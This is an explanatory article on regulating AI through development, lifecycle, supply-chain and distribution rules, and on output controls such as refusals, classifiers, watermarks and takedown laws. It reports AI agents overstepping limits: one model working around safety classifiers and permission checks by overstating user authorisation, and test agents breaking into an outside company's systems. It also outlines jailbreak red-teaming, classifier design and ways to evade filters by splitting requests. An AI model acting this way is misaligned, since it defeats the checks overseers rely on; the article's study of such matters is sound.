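# Regulating AI through development, supply chains, lifecycle and distribution

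## What does it mean to regulate AI at points other than its outputs?

AI regulation is the law that governs how people and organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some of it applies to outputs, which are the text, images and code an AI system produces in use, or the actions it takes through software. The usual way to control outputs is content moderation, where an AI company or online platform blocks, removes, labels or demotes a particular prompt or output. Other laws instead set conditions on the data a model learns from, the chips that run it, the tests its developer carries out before release, or the websites and shops that offer it to the public.

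Laws that regulate AI's outputs are easily lumped together with laws that regulate AI at other points. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law and AI, US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press describes them all as "AI legislation".

### One image model, from chip to selfie

The Stable Diffusion model turns written descriptions into pictures, and public documents name many of those who helped make it. Its developers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser of the research group CompVis, trained it on A100 chips, which the US company Nvidia designs. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the fact sheet that accompanies the model, puts the training at 150,000 hours of chip time on Amazon's cloud service in the eastern United States. The training data came from LAION-5B, an open collection of images and captions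 that its compilers scraped from the internet, including adult material.

During training, software added random noise to an image, the model predicted the noise, and the software adjusted the model to make its next prediction a little better. After 431,000 such steps, the developers had the first version's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

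Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 (Miltner, *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*, 2024). Its developers made it an open-weight model by putting its weights on Hugging Face, a model host, which is a site where people can upload, download or run AI models. People can generally use a closed model only through the developer's own website or software connection, so the developer can control every use (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025). Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see how they use it.

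That person can also fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further to change what it does. A popular method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Hawkins and colleagues found that training an add-on to imitate one real person can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. They counted almost 35,000 such variants that were free to download.

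Prisma Labs, which owns the photo-editing app Lensa, built a feature on Stable Diffusion that made fantasy portraits of its customers. Users uploaded 10 to 20 photos, chose a gender and paid, according to the news article *Avatars Gone Wild*. The terms of service disallowed nudes. A reporter for MIT Technology Review (2022) tried the feature and got 100 portraits of herself, of which 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in very little clothing. When she chose male as her gender, the app produced portraits of her clothed.

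The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has names for some of these people, which the European Commission lists on its *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and fit into many products), or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. If the Act had applied in 2022, Prisma Labs would have been a provider, specifically a "downstream provider", because it built its system around a model. The reporter would have been neither a provider nor a deployer if she had taken her selfies for fun. A portrait studio that ran its clients' photos through Lensa would have been a deployer.

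Writers outside EU policy circles often use these terms differently. LawAI calls the app maker the deployer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, deliberately do the same so that they have a word for the firms between a model's developer and its user. The AI Act's usage applies from here on.

| Step | In this case | LawAI's name | Name in the AI Act's definitions |
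|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Chip designers and manufacturers | None |
| Computing | Amazon Web Services | Cloud compute providers | None |
| Training data | LAION | Data suppliers | None |
| Model | CompVis, Stability AI | Model developers | Provider |
| Hosting | Hugging Face | Enabling platforms (nearest fit) | None for a bare model; perhaps "distributor" for a finished system |
| App | Prisma Labs | Application deployers | Provider (downstream) |
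| Picture | The person with the phone | End users | None if private; deployer if professional |

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that provide chips, computing, data, models and tools to one another. Upstream means nearer to the origin of those inputs, and downstream means nearer to the final user. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as a web with loops rather than a simple chain, because the data that users generate often goes back upstream to improve the models, and one company can hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot.

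### What event breaches the duty?

Whether a rule regulates outputs or something else depends on what has to happen for someone to break it. The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has both kinds in a single section. It gives an online platform 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate picture published without the consent of the person shown. A platform violates this rule by leaving the picture up past the deadline. The same section requires the platform to set up a way to make such requests and to post a plain-language notice about it, which a platform can fail to do even if it has never carried such a picture.

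The two duties also require different proof. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, the regulator can check the notice by visiting the site, but to enforce the removal duty it needs a complaint showing that someone made a valid request and that the image is still up. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces both duties, and platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026).

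A non-output rule is a legal duty that someone can breach even though no system has produced any particular harmful output. For example, a company that skips a required test of its model breaches its duty even if the model turns out to be harmless. One statute may contain several duties, so each must be classified separately. A duty's purpose doesn't determine its classification. The duty to post a notice under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a non-output rule, even though the notice exists to get pictures removed.

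This line differs from the one between preventing harm and responding to it, though the two are easy to confuse. LawAI classes incident reporting with content takedown because both come after something has gone wrong, but the breach test separates them. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads, for instance, to a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether a provider has met its reporting duty depends on whether it reported the incident promptly, not on how bad the incident was.

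LawAI argues that preventive rules are more valuable when the harm can't be undone, but they require lawmakers to guess what the harm will be, and because AI has so many uses, lawmakers may forbid too much. Rules that respond to harm let lawmakers learn from actual cases, but only after people have been harmed.

### Four groups, and where they come from

Non-output rules fall into four groups: development, lifecycle, supply chain and distribution.

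Development rules govern how a company makes a model, including what data it uses, how it trains the model, and what records it keeps. One example is the duty of providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, to detect and correct biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, refers to this duty and lets providers process sensitive personal data to prepare for it.

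Lifecycle rules cover a model's later stages, from testing and release to updates and withdrawal. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents.

Both groups come mainly from product safety law, as the EU's AI Act shows. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to demonstrate that it meets the requirements (a "conformity assessment") and put a CE mark on it, as a toymaker does with a toy. Market surveillance authorities can then act against the system, and the Act defines recall and withdrawal. What triggers the Act also comes from product law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current scope clause, under which the Act binds anyone who places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they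 are based. American law offers models for incident reporting. Makers of medical devices report injuries to one federal agency, and companies with self-driving cars report crashes to another. The analogy with products is limited because a provider may update an AI system every month after selling it, and because no company can take back model weights that thousands of strangers have copied.

Supply-chain rules apply to those who supply what AI developers need, such as chips and computing power. The best-known are the US export controls on advanced chips, introduced in late 2022. An exporter who needs a licence and ships without one has broken the law, whatever the buyer uses the chips for. Supply-chain rules have precedents in older controls on weapons and dual-use goods, and in banking law. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, traces the banking argument to Egan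 and Heim, who wanted the US government to make cloud companies verify their customers for advanced AI work, much as anti-money-laundering law makes banks do. LawAI observes that a cloud company can also cut off a customer at once, as a bank can freeze an account. *Beyond Training* also reports Alexander's objection that efficient open-weight models make such chokepoints partly obsolete, because people can run these models without going through a handful of big cloud companies.

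Distribution rules determine who may offer a model or system to others, and on what terms. Since 2 December 2026, as Radel-Cormann reports in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, the EU has banned placing undressing tools on the market. These are systems that make fake nude or sexual images of real people. Lawmakers also draw on the law of online intermediaries, the companies that carry what other people upload. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for users' posts, while EU law relies on notice and takedown. It is doubtful that either approach suits companies that host models. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, call moderating these hosts one of the trickiest problems in platform governance so far, because an AI system can "contain" content and also be an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a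 photograph by looking at it, but a model's images can't be seen until someone runs it, and there is no limit to how many it can make.

### Overlaps and hybrids

The groups overlap. Testing a model halfway through training, for example, belongs to both development and lifecycle. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts the AI Act and two sets of technical standards into nine categories and assigns the categories to lifecycle stages, but three of them, including risk management and audit, apply throughout the lifecycle.

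The boundary with content moderation is also blurred. Some laws require a company to build a control over outputs into its product, and the company breaks the law by leaving the control out. The July amendment to the AI Act, for example, covers systems meant for undressing people in images, but also general image tools for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider may not market one of these without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, meaning technical or organisational measures against harmful use. The European Union's list of possible measures includes development steps, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, and ordinary content moderation, such as filtering outputs and acting on complaints.

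Marketing the tool without adequate safeguards is enough for a breach. A regulator will probably still have to produce or find images to show that the outcome is reproducible. But the safeguards need only prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, so a single image does not by itself prove a breach.

How well hybrids work depends a good deal on who has the legal duty. MIT Technology Review's *The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me—without my consent* (2022) reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had released the original model with a safety filter and that Lensa did not appear to have used it. If that is right, a law requiring the model's developer to supply a filter would have changed nothing for the reporter, but a law requiring the app maker to run one probably would have. Neither law does much against someone who downloads the weights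 and works alone, because that person can leave the filter out.

### Other maps of the same ground

LawAI sorts interventions by actor, into the seven stages named in the table, so its categories don't match the four groups. It lists pre-release testing under model developers and incident reporting under application deployers, though both are lifecycle duties. Its platform stage includes both labels on AI-generated posts, which are content moderation, and identity checks on people who buy laboratory chemicals. This arrangement is probably more useful to a legislator who has decided what to require but not whom to require it of. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) adds that the choice of whom to regulate depends on the type of supply chain, because a firm that builds everything in-house can fix its own faults, while a small business that rents a model over the internet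 may lack the access to fix anything and needs a way to pass problems back to the supplier.

LawAI argues that the further upstream a rule acts, the blunter it is. Limits on chip sales hold back medical research and climate modelling along with weapons work, because all three use the same chips. Such limits suit the few dangers that can be recognised without knowing the circumstances. An app maker or a platform can see how AI is used, so it can ban AI-made political advertisements while leaving other political speech alone. But it has to monitor what its customers make, which is hard to do well at the scale of a large service.

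## What can control of outputs do, and where does it fail?

To stop harmful exchanges, the company behind a closed model can train it to refuse, filter conversations, or close users' accounts. If a harmful answer gets out anyway, a hidden mark may identify it as AI-made, and the platform where someone posts it can take it down. Each of these measures misses some cases, so companies combine them. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, calls this "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

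### Refusals, filters and accounts

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal comes from the model itself. People try to get round this training with jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this safeguard.

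A classifier backs up the refusals. It is a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation and blocks it if it looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's works. While the model writes its answer, a "probe" runs a small calculation on the model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier scores the exchange, and the system decides on a weighted average of the two scores. Both stages evaluate the answer together with the prompt. An earlier version evaluated answers on their own, and testers got past it with answers that looked harmless without the question.

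A user whose request is blocked can still get an answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a less capable model answers instead, as Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Companies also look at users' behaviour over time. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers higher-risk, and monitors more of their history. This requires records. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that people had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days to use Fable 5. A company can then ban an account, but it may know little about the person behind it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models, and Anthropic suspended everyone's access because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. A company in that position will also struggle to recognise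 a banned user who comes back under another name.

### Marks and removal

Companies largely designed those layers themselves. The law acts more directly on the marking of outputs and on their removal from platforms.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while those already on the market had until 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty is a hybrid because it applies to outputs but doesn't depend on what they show, so even an unmarked picture of a teapot breaches it. Article 50 also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text about matters of public interest. A voluntary code of practice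 sets out practical steps to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

Marking text is harder than marking a file, which can carry signed information about its origin. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next word, and a text watermark slightly shifts those choices to leave a statistical pattern that readers can't see. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version adds no hidden characters and can't be traced to a person or chat. Critics argue that altering word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the code's drafting, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, and the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

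A mark is weak evidence of authorship. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude's mark may appear in text that Claude processed but didn't write, so an essay that a student wrote and Claude tidied up might carry one. Marking also fails to prevent harms that don't depend on deception. For example, a fake nude harms the person it depicts even if it is perfectly watermarked.

For that case, US law relies on removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour deadline applies to deepfakes as well as real photographs, and platforms must also remove copies, according to FTC consumer advice republished by Hays Post (2026). The Act requires only reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, so a newly generated picture of the same person probably needs a new request. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images knowingly. On 20 May 2026, the day after platforms had to start complying, the FTC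 announced that it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites (Newsroom America). Since the deadline runs from a request, the duty doesn't help victims who don't know they can make one.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services that host users' content to provide a way to report illegal material and to handle the reports promptly, though it sets no fixed deadline in hours. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) contrasts this after-the-fact approach with the AI Act's requirements, which apply before a product is sold. Under the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and damage to public debate. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The DSA has no special rules for language models, but it applies to them when a covered platform builds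 one in.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has a similar pair of duties. Services where users share content must assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps against it, and they must remove such material swiftly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Under the breach test, the British and European risk duties are non-output rules, because a platform that skips its assessment breaks the law regardless of what its users have posted.

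### How well do the filters work?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifier added 0.38% to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues ran the two-stage version on a month of real traffic. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, while using a small fraction of the computation the first version needed.

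Anthropic also paid people to attack the filter. The testers looked for a technique that would work across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning a technique that got detailed answers to more than five of the questions. No technique got all eight answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Anthropic was testing its own product on a narrow set of topics, and experts outside the paid programme had broken an earlier two-stage design with a lot of effort and automated tools. Even so, these are probably the best published figures for a filter in use.

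Outside tests show that some companies' models are much harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive models.

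FAR.AI points out that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will try another, so the weakest capable model matters more than the average one. All the weaknesses it found were of known types with known defences. If that is right, much of the gap comes from how much companies choose to invest.

Output controls also burden some lawful users more than others. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback to a weaker model. But Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August 2026 cut those fallbacks by about 85%, but the classifier still stopped requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which ruled the model out for professional drug research. Intent is hard to judge in this field. Scientists developed the blood-pressure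 drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a request for help with similar work today might look much like a poisoner's.

### A billion prompts a day

A filter with very small error rates still makes many mistakes when it screens a large number of prompts. Suppose a service receives one billion prompts a day, of which 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful and the rest are lawful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful prompts stops 9,900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful prompts, it blocks about a million of them, so only about 1% of the prompts it blocks are harmful.

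Now suppose a second reviewer checks every prompt the filter flags and upholds the block on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the lawful ones.

| Per day | Filter alone | Filter and second review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 9,900 | 9,405 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 100 | 595 |
| Lawful prompts blocked | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | about 1% | about 48% |

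The second stage clears 99% of the wrongly blocked users, but it lets almost six times as many harmful prompts through, because either stage can now miss them. A company can catch some of these by setting the first stage to flag more prompts, as Anthropic does, since a false alarm there only leads to a second check. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05%. At a billion prompts a day, that would mean 55 million second checks and 500,000 refusals. If only 10,000 prompts were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would still be mistakes.

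People can't do much of this reviewing. Even the million or so daily flags in the simpler example, at a minute each, would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The second reviewer is therefore usually another AI system, and people review only the hardest cases or appeals.

The share of blocked prompts that are harmful depends mostly on how rare harmful prompts are and how often the filter flags lawful ones. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about half of what the single filter blocked would be harmful. At the original, lower rate of harmful prompts, wrongly flagging 0.01% of lawful prompts instead of 0.1% would raise the share from 1% to about 9%. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the share, although it cuts the misses from 100 to 10. The true rate of harmful prompts is hard to know, partly because a company can't count the ones it fails to notice.

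The example also assumes that people give up when the filter blocks a harmful prompt, but determined attackers try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. Account-level controls matter because 99 blocked requests from one account are much easier to notice than one.

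### Precision, speed and context

Despite those false alarms, a filter is far more selective than a limit on chips. It can block help with nerve agents and still let the same model do someone's accounts. Anthropic used its broad biology filter this way, and says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

Companies can also change a filter quickly. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with the order that took the model offline. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set its filters to block some requests it believed were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Widening this margin makes jailbreaks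 less useful because many of them only unlock requests inside it.

A classifier that reads a whole conversation can also use context to distinguish a question about a historical computer virus from a request to build one. But some differences aren't in the text. Security professionals break into systems for clients who have hired them, and Anthropic notes that who is doing this work, and under what authorization, separates it from a crime. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block such work for everyone until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to known professionals. Taking a user's word for it is a poor substitute for checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than another recent Claude model. Anthropic gives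 direct access to the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

### Harm that never meets a filter in time

All of this assumes that the company runs the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave out the filter, and there is no account to ban or log to review. Trained refusals come with the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken them. Platforms can still remove what that person posts, since a moderator can take down a picture without knowing which model made it, but this doesn't help when a picture is sent privately to blackmail someone.

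Removal also comes after publication. LawAI gives the example of a deepfake that spreads in the last days of an election, when a remedy may come too late to matter. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours after a victim's request to delete an intimate image, but the victim's classmates may have saved it by then. LawAI also notes that companies initially bear the cost of preventive rules, while remedies after the event leave victims to suffer the harm and then seek redress. That is hardest on people who can't afford a lawyer.

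Other harmful projects consist of pieces that look harmless. Within one conversation, a filter that reads everything can often detect the combination. Cunningham and colleagues found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt once their classifier read prompts and answers together. Disguising a request also makes the model's answers less accurate. Two such techniques lowered a Claude model's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. But a patient user can spread the pieces over weeks, several accounts or several companies. No company then sees the whole project, and each answer may be appropriate on its own.

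The harmful output of an AI agent, which carries out tasks through software, may be an action. Unlike published content, a deleted database or a completed payment can't be taken down, so the filter has to stop the action before it happens. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after its agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test. It also planned to release Astra with classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop actions that look unauthorised. The company warned that these classifiers would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another firm's software is calling the model, the task stops.

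An agent can also get round the controls itself. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

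## What can the law require of companies that train models?

Legislators can set rules on how companies train models and on what they must find out and publish about the results. Such rules are in force in the European Union, California and China, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute. The European and American laws mostly require companies to keep records, run tests, write plans and publish information. None of them sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training.

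### The EU's two tiers

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the authorities this documentation if they ask. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

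The copyright policy matters because EU law generally lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website, and the provider must have a way to find and obey such notices. The summary of training content is much less detailed than a list of works. Under the official template, the provider names the main datasets and the web domains it scraped most. A summary for Stable Diffusion would have named the LAION-5B dataset, but a photographer could not have used the summary to find out whether the dataset included her pictures.

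Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that store it from attack. Security matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

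These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They became enforceable a year later, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

Although Article 55 mentions risks from development, the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff is therefore harder to regulate under the Act. However, a provider may have to notify the Commission before release, because notice is due within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk.

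### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

An engineer can't tell what to do from phrases such as "adequate level of cybersecurity". Independent experts wrote a code with more practical detail, which the European Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, explains the code's three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a form for the documentation, and the Copyright chapter sets out steps for the copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

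Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet its legal duties and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories can rely on the code until official technical standards replace it, and they expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

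The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations. Meta declined to sign, and none of the big Chinese developers are on the list.

The safety chapter requires much more than paperwork. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes a measure under which signatories base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Another measure requires them to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the Commission's AI Office.

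### What a safety framework contains

California put a similar approach into statute with *SB 53* (2025), which requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The framework only has to address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes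 biased hiring software and fake nudes, even if they hurt many people.

Within those limits, the framework has to cover ten topics. A company must describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it widely in-house. For example, it might commit not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon until a filter reliably blocks such help. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, guards unreleased weights, responds to safety incidents and makes sure that its staff carry out the plan. Finally, it must describe how it draws on existing standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. Those risks include models getting round oversight, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did with its safety classifiers.

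Alongside the framework, a large developer has to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but has to explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. It also has to send California regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. These summaries give the state information about models that no customer has seen. The EU largely lacks this information.

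New York's RAISE Act is now almost a copy of California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten topics as California's law but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Large developers will also have to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator, name their main owners and share the office's running costs. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York's requirements could become stricter without another vote in the legislature.

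### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework. If a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release, the developer breaks the law by releasing a model without those tests. A competitor whose framework promises outside testing "where appropriate" would probably not break the law by releasing the same model without them.

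This approach spares legislators from settling scientific questions that researchers still dispute, and it lets each company change its methods as the field moves. The law also makes it harder for companies to drop their promises quietly. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it may not make materially misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. But a precise promise creates more legal exposure than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer has reason to remove the details that make a framework useful.

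An outside standard is set by law, so a company can fail it even while fully following its own plan. For example, New York's original act, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and restricted the release of models that failed this test. Under that requirement, a court could have decided that a company's plan was too weak.

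Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint is fair, since nobody had established what counts as a reasonable risk from a model that might help to make a weapon. But courts routinely apply vague standards of reasonable care to surgeons and engineers, and those standards become clearer as cases accumulate. The amendment removed the reasonable-risk test. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

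An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether companies were following their own plans, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final act dropped the audits and only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

There is little evidence yet that either state's approach makes models safer. SB 53 notes that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so it is hard to tell how much of what they do now is due to the law. The law's clearest effect is on a company that would otherwise publish nothing or abandon its framework when a competitor got ahead.

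### Washington and the states

The federal government has spent a year trying to override, or "pre-empt", state AI laws. A valid act of Congress overrides a conflicting state law. An executive order normally doesn't by itself, and Congress has not passed an act on frontier AI.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes federal attempts to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The White House published a proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center,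 a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state laws.

None of these steps has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the steps may have influenced state legislators. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress has been moving towards a narrower form of pre-emption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The state laws it targets include SB 53 and RAISE, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)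 from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees.

In return, the bill would hold developers to more of an outside standard than either state does. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would need a yearly independent audit. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are enough to keep a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits.

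On 19 November Trahan proposed a change that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective if, for instance, it requires less disclosure but stricter testing. If the bill hasn't passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Filing and training data in China

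China's main rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials examine the service before they accept the filing, so the procedure works much like a licence. Research that a company doesn't offer to the public is exempt.

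The measures also require providers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, sets numerical thresholds for the general duties. Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. After collection, people review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. A national standard has served this purpose since November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare for the assessment.

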